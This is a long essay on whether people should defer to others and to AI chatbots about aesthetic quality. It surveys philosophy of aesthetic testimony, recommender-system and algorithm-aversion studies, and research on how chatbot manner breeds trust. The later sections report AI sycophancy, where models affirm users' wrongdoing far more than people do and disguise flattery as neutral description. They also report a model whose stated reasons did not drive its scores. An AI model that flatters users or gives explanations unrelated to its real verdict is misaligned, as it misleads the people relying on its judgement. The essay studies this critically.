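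Some pessimists hold that testimony can't give Evelyn knowledge that the film is great. Others hold that it can, but that a further norm forbids her to settle the matter that way. On the second view, she is like a juror who learns from a newspaper that the defendant has confessed. He may well know about the confession, but he isn't allowed to base his verdict on it.

One argument that testimony yields no aesthetic knowledge is that there are no aesthetic truths to pass on. But then someone who has watched *Citizen Kane* five times wouldn't know that it was great either, so the argument can't explain why watching is better than being told, which is what pessimists about testimony want to explain. Another argument is that every beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way, so nobody can fully grasp the claim that a painting is beautiful without seeing it. Malcolm Budd replies that people understand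 the claim that a door is green without having seen its particular shade.

Aaron Meskin offers a milder explanation. He sees no special barrier to learning about beauty from other people, but thinks that those who talk about art are often unreliable, because some are snobs and others lack the education. On his view, Evelyn could rely on the editor if she had good evidence that he was competent and sincere, and the same would presumably apply to a chatbot.

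Robert Hopkins is the best-known defender of the view that other people's word can give us aesthetic knowledge, but a norm forbids us to use it. He leaves open what the norm is. It might be the acquaintance principle, which requires first-hand experience of the work, or a requirement to grasp for oneself what makes the work good. Critics reply that only evidence bears on whether a person should believe something, so it is hard to see how a belief could be knowledge if the person ought not to hold it.

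Pessimists also point out that it sounds wrong to call *Guernica* harrowing without having seen it, and that adding "but I haven't seen it" sounds worse. Many optimists, who think testimony can be a proper basis for an aesthetic belief, accept this as a reason not to assert such things, but not as a reason not to believe them. Jon Robson also questions whether people are as reluctant to adopt others' verdicts as pessimists assume. He argues that people are poor judges of where their aesthetic opinions come from and may take more of them from others than they realise.

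### Films, rap lessons and a Turner

Optimists also point out that people go to films because friends praise them and buy expensive tickets because critics recommend them. Keren Gorodeisky observes that it is hard to explain why people spend so much time and money this way unless they come close to knowing that the works are good. Pessimists can answer that most recommendations come with reasons, and that a weak hint is enough to choose between two unfamiliar novels.

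In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, Nguyen (2017) describes cases in which people rely on testimony more heavily. In one, a parent with plain musical tastes hears nothing worthwhile in rap, but a friend who teaches music theory assures him that it is complex and valuable, so he pays for his child to attend a rap academy. Hopkins explains ordinary recommendations by arguing that the norm against relying on testimony lapses when someone has to choose a film and has nothing else to go on. This explanation doesn't fit the parent, who has listened to plenty of rap and lets his friend's opinion outweigh his own.

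In another pair of cases, a man studies a painting by Turner and can't see any beauty in it, but artists and art historians he trusts agree that it is a landmark. It would be sensible for him to hang it in a small museum he runs, but ridiculous to hang it in his own bedroom for the rest of his life after giving up hope of ever seeing its beauty. Reliable experts are equally hard to find in both cases, so Meskin's explanation can't account for the difference. A rule about what people may assert can't either, since he asserts nothing by hanging a picture in his bedroom.

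Nguyen suggests that testimony can establish that a painting merits being found beautiful, but that a person must also find it beautiful to know that it is. A museum curator can therefore rely on experts, because a museum needs paintings with merit, whereas people choose pictures for their bedrooms because they find them beautiful. Nguyen acknowledges that his argument rests on intuitions some readers won't share. A simpler explanation is that the curator uses experts to predict what visitors will enjoy. Nguyen replies that this leaves out the embarrassment people feel about their blind spots. His partner, for example, is sure that the films of Tarkovsky and Bergman are valuable but can't respond to them because they are never funny, and she thinks this is a failing of hers.

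The son might have either kind of purpose. If he wants to send his poem to a magazine, he needs to know whether it has merit, and a sufficiently trustworthy source could tell him. If he wants to know whether the poem captures what he felt about his father, he is like someone choosing a picture for the bedroom, and even the best critic's approval won't settle the question.

### Why people want to work it out for themselves

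People argue about films as if there were right answers, yet they don't simply adopt the answers of those most likely to be right. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen explains this by comparing art appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but often play for the sake of trying. In the party game Twister, the best part is falling over, but that is fun only for someone who was trying to stay up. Similarly, people try to judge a work correctly because the attempt makes them look closely, compare details and revise their interpretations. They mainly value that activity, and only secondarily the correct judgement.

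On this account, the point of aesthetic judgement is to reach a verdict oneself, and someone who adopts an expert's verdict misses it. A marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish makes the same mistake. The expert's verdict may be true, and the person who adopts it may even know that it is, so this is a version of the view that testimony can give knowledge that one shouldn't use.

The account requires more than first-hand experience. Nguyen imagines a museum-goer called Brandon who always follows the audio tour. He looks at each painting and detail it points out, and accepts its judgement only once he has seen the relevant qualities himself. But he never decides what to look at or forms his own interpretation. His individual judgements may be sound, and Nguyen would accept them "with a bit of an eye-roll". Still, Brandon's aesthetic life is poorer than Kate's. She thinks hard about every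 film she sees, though she sometimes overreaches by condemning one she hasn't seen.

In science, people need only indirect autonomy, which means understanding why they trust a source. A patient with good reason to trust her doctor can take a pill without understanding the chemistry. Nguyen argues that people appreciating art want direct autonomy, which means grasping the reasons for the judgement itself. He allows that this depends on the purpose. An art historian tracing how a style spread between cities may have to rely on other people's descriptions of the works, because she wants the facts.

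The main objection is that people can accept a verdict and still engage with the work. Rebecca Wallbank and Andrew Reisner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that a belief taken on trust can be a starting point for further investigation. A nervous newcomer who accepts that a difficult poem is great may read it more patiently for that reason. If so, whether deference does harm depends partly on how often people keep looking after they accept a verdict, which may well vary with the person and with how much effort the work demands.

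### A verdict, a pointer and a reading list

The chatbot's reply could help the son in several ways, and Nguyen's account treats them differently. If the reply gives the poem 8 out of 10 and he concludes that it is good without rereading it, he has taken the taxi. In a similar example from Nguyen, two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, and one tries to end the argument by pointing out that 83% of critics on Rotten Tomatoes liked it. They learn nothing from the percentage about what to look at again in the film.

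This objection has less force if the son has a deadline and only needs to decide which of two poems to submit. His position is then closer to the museum curator's, and it would be sensible for him to use any reliable source. But he may also value writing for its own sake, and working out whether a stanza succeeds is a large part of writing. If so, he loses something by handing the decision to the chatbot, even if its answer is right.

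It is different if the chatbot only points something out, such as a stumble in the rhythm of line three. The son can read the line aloud, hear the stumble and decide that it suits a spade hitting a stone. He has then made the judgement himself, although the chatbot directed his attention. He would come to resemble Brandon only if he never looked at a line until a chatbot had mentioned it. That is easier to do with a chatbot than with an audio tour, because the tour covers a fixed set of paintings, while a chatbot will comment on every line of anything he pastes in.

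Nguyen does not object to recommendations, because experts are good guides to works that reward long attention. If the chatbot suggests three elegies for the son to read, he still has to judge them all himself.

Someone else's verdict can also be a good reason to doubt your own. If the son loves his middle stanza and the chatbot calls it slack, he has a reason to reread it but not yet a reason to change his mind. Philosophers have found this puzzling, because evidence that casts doubt on one opinion would normally give some support to the opposite one. Nguyen explains it by arguing that appreciation has rules that keep people engaged. Doubt gives the son a reason to return to the poem, which he could skip if he simply adopted the chatbot's opinion.

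### When an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

In medicine or engineering, people usually care more about getting the right answer than about working it out. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when they should defer to an AI system on such matters. He starts from a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an epistemic authority for someone, in a given domain and at a given time, if three things hold:

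- The source is in a substantially better position than that person to reach some goal, such as having true beliefs about the domain.
- Because of that position, it is able and prepared to help the person reach the goal.
- The person correctly believes this.

Under this definition, whether something is an authority depends on who is relying on it, so a chatbot could be an authority on metre for a beginner but not for a poetry editor. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would exclude many machines. Lange thinks some AI systems plainly do the job of an authority already, and he takes this as a reason to drop the requirement.

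Linda Zagzebski and others hold that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. Lange calls this view, when applied to machines, "AI preemptionism". The argument for it is based on track records. Suppose a system that reads scans gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, a trainee doctor is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the trainee always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right only 75% of the time, because the system is correct in six out of seven disagreements.

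The same figures show why she shouldn't discard her own opinion. The system is right about 93% of the time when she agrees with it and about 86% of the time when she doesn't, so she should give its answer either way but be more confident in it when she agrees.

Lange raises three objections to letting a machine's output replace one's own reasons, all of which philosophers had already made about human authorities. First, the authority may have overlooked something the layperson knows, and a machine's general success encourages people to assume that it has taken everything into account. Second, people can become trapped in a community that has taught them to trust a bad authority. He thinks machines make this worse, because they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users. Third, a person who gives up his own reasons may be left with none, since many systems output only an answer.

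The last two objections apply less to a chatbot than to a program that labels scans, because a chatbot can express doubt in words and gives reasons when asked. But those reasons may have had little influence on the verdict. DeepSeek R1, for example, praised precise vocabulary but hardly lowered its score when plainer words replaced it. A user who replaces his own reasons with such an explanation may be worse off than one who receives only a number and knows it has no explanation.

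Lange proposes instead that a machine's output should count as one reason among others. His rule is that people should defer to a recognised authority except in four situations: the matter lies outside its validated domain; there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the person has evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider. This is closer to the view he rejects than his description suggests, because the person still defers whenever none of the exceptions applies. The exceptions therefore matter a great deal. The son would probably fall under more than one of them, because flattery is a systematic bias and the chatbot has no information about how his father's spade sounded on the path.

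### Authority without an answer key

A medical trainee can trust a diagnostic system because someone has compared its answers with what was actually wrong with the patients. Lange doesn't discuss taste, and his standards are demanding even for medicine. He asks for sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong, and concludes that few current AI systems qualify. Medical imaging comes closest, but no test like a biopsy can show whether a judgement about a poem is right.

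The son could try to establish the chatbot's track record himself by asking it to rank twenty published poems that he knows well. If its ranking matches his, that may not show that the chatbot is a good judge. Wallbank argues that when a supposed expert agrees with us about beauty, this mainly shows that our tastes are similar, and ours may be poor. The match would therefore give the son good reason to trust the chatbot when choosing something to read tonight, since he needs a similar taste for that, but much less reason to trust it on whether his own poem deserves publication.

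He could instead ask how often a chatbot agrees with people whose opinion matters for his purpose, such as poetry editors. A chatbot can have a track record of this kind. For example, the version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on a magazine crowd's votes might count as an authority on which captions that crowd prefers. Jäger's definition allows this because it makes authority relative to a goal. But the goal is then to predict editors' choices, and the record doesn't show whether the editors are right about merit.

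It is easier to show that a model is a poor judge than that it is a good one. Tests like the one with misplaced punchlines can rule a model out even when there is no answer key, but a model that passes them may still have no better taste than the user.

Where no single source has a proven record, people often rely on consensus. Nguyen's curator trusts the art historians partly because they all agree. But Nguyen, citing Finnur Dellsén, notes that agreement among experts is valuable only if they reasoned independently. Chatbots learn from overlapping text and can share leanings, as they seemed to in the card game. Praise from five chatbots is therefore weaker evidence of quality than praise from five critics who judged the work independently.

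Human critics have no answer key either, and neither does the son's own taste, so the lack of one is not a special defect of machines. Hopkins makes the related point that philosophers who reject testimony because its reliability is hard to check seem committed to withholding judgement about art altogether. But preemption requires the authority to be substantially better placed than the person who defers. Without a key, the son can't establish that the chatbot is, so he has no good reason to replace his own judgement with its verdict. He can still treat its reply as he would an unknown reader's opinion, and give most weight to the remarks he can check against the poem.

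### Whether recommendations narrow taste

Nguyen's defence of recommendations assumes that they come from someone who knows which works repay attention. According to *Because You Watched* (Chapman and Abraham, 2025), streaming services' recommender systems instead aim to predict what a user will watch, and a prediction counts as accurate if the user picks the suggested programme and watches it. A film that somebody half-watches while ironing can meet that standard. These recommendations have a large influence on viewing, since Netflix's home page, which is filled with them, reportedly accounts for two of every three hours streamed.

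Chapman and Abraham review the worry that recommender systems weaken aesthetic autonomy, which they take to consist of both choice and judgement. Each choice of what to watch matters little, but together the choices form habits and comfort zones and limit what people are curious about. Research on subjective choices, such as picking a restaurant, suggests that the more often people repeat a choice, the more entrenched their preference becomes. A system that learns from past viewing could speed this up by always offering more of the same. People may not notice this happening. In one study cited in the review, almost two-fifths of users didn't know that their favourite service used an AI recommender.

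Recommendations can also widen taste by increasing the variety of what people watch and introducing them to unfamiliar work, and some systems deliberately include suggestions that are unusual for the user. Someone who chooses without recommendations may be even more repetitive. Repetition can also be worthwhile, because people return to old favourites for comfort or to understand them better. Whether a system narrows taste depends largely on its design. If a reader's history is ten elegies and two comic poems, a system that always recommends the most common kind will never show him another comic poem, whereas one that follows the proportions in his history will roughly preserve the mix.

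Chapman and Abraham found too little evidence for a systematic review, so their paper can't settle whether recommender systems have narrowed or widened people's taste overall. It also covers film and television services, and a chatbot differs from those in two ways that have opposite effects. A user can ask it in plain words for an elegy unlike any he has read, which he can't do with a row of thumbnails. But he can also get its opinion of the elegy before reading it, and so let it replace his judgement as well as his choice.

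## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's opinion in matters of taste

Research on machine advice, most of it older than today's chatbots, suggests that many readers would ignore a chatbot's opinion of an elegy. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more.

Some definitions of algorithm aversion collected in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* cover only cases in which the algorithm is the better adviser, while others cover any preference for a human adviser. The stricter definition is hard to apply to a poem, because nobody can show that the machine is the better judge of it.

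### Predicting which jokes a friend will like

Researchers can check a prediction about someone's taste by asking that person. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people and a recommender system predicted which jokes someone else would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and relatives.

Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column in Valley News (2016), before the paper appeared. Sixty-one pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or family, rated the same 12 jokes. Each visitor then saw the partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the other eight. The recommender made the same kind of prediction from four ratings, using patterns in the ratings of 454 people. If most people who like a joke about a boomerang also like one about a Frisbee, such a system can predict the second rating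 from the first without processing the text of either joke or having any comic judgement.

The algorithm's advantage over people was modest. *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes a Forbes article on the research, describes a comparison with 75 pairs of people, in which 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, and people did so 57% of the time. If these are accuracies for choosing between two jokes, as they appear to be, even husbands and wives were not far above chance.

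People nevertheless avoided relying on the recommender, and most still preferred jokes recommended by humans, according to *Recommendation as Generalization*, a paper on how people and algorithms recommend things. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this aversion partly to a belief that the way humans recommend things is easier to understand, and conclude that a recommender has to be both accurate and understood.

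Explaining a system may make people more willing to use it, but their greater trust may not be justified. In research on film recommendations at Penn State, people trusted a system more if told that it used other viewers' choices than if told that it matched the content of films. They did so even when it did not give the best recommendations.

Preferring a person's recommendation isn't always a mistake either. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which strangers could outperform automated systems at predicting the ratings of people with unusual tastes. The joke experiments compared the machine only with other people, so they don't show whether a user should trust it over himself. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

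### Practical questions and matters of taste

The reluctance extends well beyond jokes. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Lehmann and Bos found that people in many domains trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for marketers, they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. They report evidence from four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000.

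How people describe a task affects how subjective it seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* summarises a test in which people were more likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice when the text claimed that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. The claim did not make dating more objective, and clicking on the advertisement does not show that someone would follow the advice. But a chatbot that marks a poem out of 10 for imagery, rhythm and structure may have a similar effect by making the poem's quality seem measurable.

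Castelo and colleagues also found that people use algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seem to have more humanlike feelings. They suggest telling consumers that algorithms can detect and understand human emotions. A chatbot can give this impression without such a message, for example by replying to an elegy with a paragraph about grief.

*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (American Marketing Association, 2020) describes studies by Longoni and Cian with more than 3,000 participants. People were more willing to accept an AI's recommendation when they cared about a product's practical qualities than when they cared about sensory pleasure. The researchers call this the "word-of-machine" effect. For example, someone buying a desk lamp might accept a machine's advice on brightness but ask a friend which lamp looks best.

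A request for feedback on a poem usually mixes matters of fact and taste. If the effect carries over, the son with the garden poem will accept the chatbot's spelling corrections and perhaps its syllable count for line three, but give less weight to its opinion that the ending is moving. This would be sensible if the chatbot were better at spelling and counting syllables than at judging endings, but less so if he were only following a general belief about what machines can do.

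People don't dislike algorithmic advice in general. Participants in *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on automated decisions, knew that a human's and an algorithm's recommendations were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm's in 66% of cases, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. Nobody can truthfully tell users that a chatbot judges beauty as accurately as a person does, so users' prior beliefs about machines can influence them more.

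The recommenders in the joke, dating and shopping research only supplied a pick or a prediction, and users couldn't ask what it meant or object to it. *Online recommenders' anthropomorphism improves user response to hedonic and benefit-based product appeals* reports that people respond better to appeals based on pleasure when the recommender seems human, because it then seems more able to learn. The studies from around 2019 may therefore overstate how much people would resist a chatbot.

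### Choosing an adviser and being swayed by one

Most of these studies recorded which source people trusted or chose, which is different from deference. A woman may insist that she would never trust a machine's opinion of a film, and still rate the film higher because she saw the machine's predicted score of 4.5 stars.

There is some evidence that people follow a machine's opinion in matters of taste. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of recommendations that mention a user's friends, cites earlier research showing that displaying a recommender's predicted ratings changes the ratings people then give. An experiment on dating shows that an algorithm can also influence preferences without openly giving advice. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022) describe earlier research by two of the team in which an algorithm's explicit recommendations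 influenced people's voting preferences but not their dating preferences. The algorithm did influence whom people wanted to date when it instead made certain candidates familiar by showing them more often.

A direct test of deference to a chatbot would have people rate a poem, see the chatbot's verdict and rate the poem again. The weight they gave the verdict would be:

weight = (second rating − first rating) / (chatbot's rating − first rating)

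If the son gives his poem a 6, the chatbot gives it a 9 and he then changes his score to 7, the weight is one third. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the chatbot's score, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it completely.

No experiment published since 2025 seems to have tested whether people change their rating of a poem, picture or joke after seeing a chatbot's verdict. Such an experiment should have one group rate the poem twice without seeing a verdict, because people can change their minds merely by rereading. If that group's ratings rise from 6 to 6.5, half of the son's one-point change could have happened anyway. Another group should see the same verdict attributed to a human critic, since algorithm aversion and appreciation are differences in how people respond to a machine and to a person. The researchers should also choose the verdict at random. If the chatbot gives its own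 verdict, its high scores may go with a rise in readers' scores simply because good poems improve on a second reading.

To measure deference, experiments would have to test a machine's scores given alone separately from scores given with reasons, because a reader who checks a reason against the poem and agrees with it has not deferred.

### Moral dilemmas as the nearest test

The closest recent experiment concerns moral decisions rather than taste. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people hear a group give the same wrong answer before giving their own. The researchers asked 165 people to respond to 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several.

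A control group answered without hearing anyone else. The other three groups heard scripted answers, which went against accepted moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard them from other people on a video call, six of whom were secretly working with the researchers. Another heard them from a synthetic voice they believed was an autonomous AI. The third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. An assistant played recordings of all the voice's answers, so no language model took part.

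The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them clearly less. On an index where they take a lower score to mean more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers.

Participants said their answer aloud and then entered an answer on a private form. The two answers differed 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons, and 0.8% in the group that heard bare answers. Much of the agreement with the human majority was evidently for show, while people who agreed with the AI nearly always did so in private too. Similarly, a guest may laugh at a host's joke out of politeness, but he has less need to keep up appearances with a chatbot, so if he agrees with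 its opinion of the joke, he may well believe it.

The main result is less certain than it sounds because the paper describes its index confusingly. According to the paper, the index measures distance from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, but the scripted answers were meant to contradict the control group's. If so, a low score would mean that people had resisted the script. The conclusion holds only if the "predicted" answers were really the scripted ones.

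The finding that an AI that gave reasons was as persuasive as a human majority also rests on the lack of a significant difference between two groups of about 40 people. The margin of error allows for a difference as large as the one between the two AI groups. No human group gave reasons, so a person who offered the same justifications might have been more persuasive than the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasons matter than that an AI is as persuasive as a human majority.

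The researchers interviewed some participants afterwards. Those who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained, and one called it "a soulless machine". Those who had heard reasons credited it with knowing moral norms. One said that the AI had made the right position clearer, but that the decision had been entirely their own. Someone who adopts an AI's verdict in this way may not report having deferred, so surveys that ask users whether they follow a chatbot's taste could miss this kind of deference.

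Moral dilemmas resemble questions of taste in that they have no agreed answers, people regard them as personal, and many think machines lack the feelings needed to answer them. If a sentence of justification can overcome those doubts about a matter of life and death, it may do so more easily for a poem, where a wrong judgement does little harm.

But anyone who accepts that the right choice is the one that saves the most lives can apply that principle to a new dilemma, whereas no comparable principle shows that a poem is beautiful. People also seldom face a choice between one life and five, and may have no settled response for a machine to change. A man who has just heard the Frisbee pun and didn't find it funny already has a response, and a chatbot's explanation of the double meaning probably won't change it. The result is more likely to apply to matters of taste when people are unsure what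 they felt, such as when a newcomer reads a difficult modern poem.

### Believing that a machine made the work

A larger body of research examines how people respond to art they believe a machine made. The machine in those experiments is the author, not the critic, but researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" when discussing both kinds of experiment. *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (Bower and Steyvers, 2021) presents its study of jokes as a test of aversion, although no participant received advice.

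Some of these experiments vary what people are told about who made the work. Agudo and colleagues showed 249 people the same video of improvised piano music and painting, all produced by an AI. Those told the artists were human said it moved them more (4.1 versus 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10) and rated the artists' sensitivity higher (5.8 versus 4.0). The sensitivity rating is partly about the artist, so a person could reasonably rate a machine lower on it without thinking less of the music.

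Bower and Steyvers found no such effect with jokes. They took 60 jokes from Reddit and labelled each one as human-made for some participants and AI-made for others. The 83 participants rated the jokes 2.83 out of 5 on average under the human label and 2.77 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also saw 20 jokes actually written by GPT-2, a 2019 model much weaker than current ones. These averaged 1.42, and the contrast may have made the Reddit jokes labelled as AI-made seem better.

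People tend to think that work they like was made by a human when they aren't told its source. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. More than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, was made by a human, and most then named a favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, people were still about 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was almost the same for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones, so an ability to recognise human work can't explain it.

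The participants also gave their opinion of AI art, from 1 for the most negative to 5 for the most positive.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was AI-made | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Thought their AI-made favourite was human | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |

More than a third of the people who most disliked AI art chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

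It isn't clear whether people think a human made a picture because they like it, or like it more because they already think a human made it. Something in the picture, such as an air of purpose, could also prompt both. Chen and colleagues reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point out of 7 was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of guessing "human". But the consent page said the study was about authorship, so people may already have been guessing while they rated.

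Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, found the same connection among 126 Czech readers. The readers could tell whether short passages of verse were by a human or an AI only 45.8% of the time, and they gave lower ratings to those they thought were by an AI. Yet on average they rated GPT-4.5's stanzas at least as highly as the human ones.

Suspicion of machine authors seems fairly stable. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed about 1,000 Germans in 2022 and another 1,000 in 2023. Both groups preferred human authors across a wide range of topics, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

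These preferences do not show how much weight people would give a chatbot's criticism. A reader may want poems only from people who have lost a father and still think a machine could spot a weak stanza. Someone who enjoys AI-generated pictures may not care about a chatbot's opinion of them. To separate the two attitudes, researchers could tell readers that either a person or an AI wrote a poem, and independently vary whether they say a person or an AI rated it 8 out of 10.

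## How a chatbot's manner creates the appearance of expertise

Someone who distrusts machines in matters of taste can still be impressed by a particular reply. The chatbot's comments on the garden poem are fluent, orderly and confident. They include reasons and some praise, and its replies stay polite if the son objects. These would be fair signs of expertise in a human critic, because people usually need years of reading and practice to write that way. A language model writes that way by default, whether or not its verdict is any good.

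Researchers have tested several of these features separately, but mostly with factual questions or personal conflicts, so applying the results to poems involves some guesswork.

### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Every participant saw 40 trivia or academic questions, each with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2.

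In one experiment, researchers kept the answer the same but varied how it was presented. The explanation was long, short or missing, and the reply expressed high, medium or low confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is A". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The extra words didn't help people notice wrong answers, as they might have by exposing bad reasoning. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people put more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, identified the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, so the explanations failed to convey information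 that the models contained.

Relying on the model was still often sensible. On the academic questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas the son has read his own poem and has an opinion of it.

Replies that began with "I am not sure" also lowered people's confidence considerably. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users would probably defer less to a chatbot that admitted doubt about the garden poem's last stanza, but developers would have no answer key for deciding how much doubt it should express.

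The experiment tested length and stated confidence, but not fluency, because all the explanations were fluent. Testing fluency would require presenting the same reasons in both smooth and clumsy prose. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, the models' photography critiques were two to three times as long as the human ones. If photographers respond to length as the experiment's participants did, they will trust the longer critiques more, even when the extra sentences add nothing useful.

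### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show users a summary of the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer, or at least a label such as "evaluating". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such displays can encourage deference. A displayed chain of thought reads like a person working through a problem, so users come to see the system as reasoning. They defer when they also believe that the system is better placed to judge than they are, just as they wouldn't let just anyone who can reason interpret a contract for them. Lack and colleagues think this belief comes partly from machines' old reputation for precision and objectivity, and partly from newer claims that AI outperforms people.

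Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and ran no experiment. They say that a visible chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference, and the experiments they cite mostly concern medical explanations rather than visible chains of thought. In one, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts said that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

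Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, and treat this as a sign of deference. But someone looking up a shop's opening hours may skip the source because a mistake would hardly matter.

The moral-dilemma experiment by Venerina and colleagues gives the argument some support, because an AI that added a sentence or two of justification swayed people more than one that gave only answers. But those justifications were reasons for a conclusion, not a display of the system's thinking. Researchers could test the effect of the display by giving three groups of readers the same verdict on a poem, one with no chain of thought, one with the chain of thought for that poem, and one with a chain of thought generated for a different poem.

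Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That may be good advice in a hospital, where doctors can rely on clinical trials of the tool. For a poem, it would remove the most useful part of the reply, the remarks that the son can check against the lines. He couldn't do that with a display that only reads "weighing the imagery against the form."

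### Agreement

Flattery affects people's opinion of an adviser as well as of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with requests for personal advice. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do (the models are listed in their 2025 preprint of the same title).

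The headline result of Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure combines general requests for advice with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers forum users had judged to be at fault, so the human rate there was zero. A percentage increase over zero is undefined, so the 49% must be a gap in percentage points. On the general requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear side, and the median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

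Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a scenario and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a person. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were on a seven-point scale after a flattering reply than after a critical one.

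| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Scenario, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People who received flattering replies also had more trust in the adviser's ability and honesty. The effect appeared in their writing as well as their ratings. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages that participants had written to the other person in the conflict and found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

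The experiments had no neutral condition. For the live chat, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The results therefore don't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. An equivalent test with poems would compare a chatbot that admires everything with one that dislikes everything, and it would not be surprising if poets preferred the first. A fairer comparison would include a critic who praises an image but also says that the middle stanza is slack.

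A warm tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right, so removing friendly phrases would probably not solve the problem. The flattery was often hard to recognise. Stanford University quotes a model's reply to someone who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. This sounds neutral, but it excuses him. A chatbot can flatter a poet in the same way by calling a limp stanza a deliberate withholding of energy.

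Participants rated flattering and critical AIs as equally objective. Researchers at Stanford University take this as a sign that people couldn't tell when a model was flattering them. Both chatbots may also have seemed equally partial, since each took one side throughout. In the experiment that varied the source of the advice, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so an impartial manner may make flattery more persuasive.

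### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

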